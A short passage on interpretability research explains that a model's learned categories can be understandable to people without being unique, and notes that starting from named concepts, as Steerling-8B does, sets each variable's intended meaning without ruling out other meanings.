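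Categories can also be understandable without being unique. For example, sorting words by grammar or by topic gives types that people can name. A program with one type too many might split nouns into people and things in one run and verbs into past and present in another, and both results could make sense.

Repeated training can provide evidence that the learned categories are unique, but only tests with people can show whether people understand them. Starting with named concepts, as Steerling-8B does, sets the intended meaning of each variable, but the variable may also represent other things.
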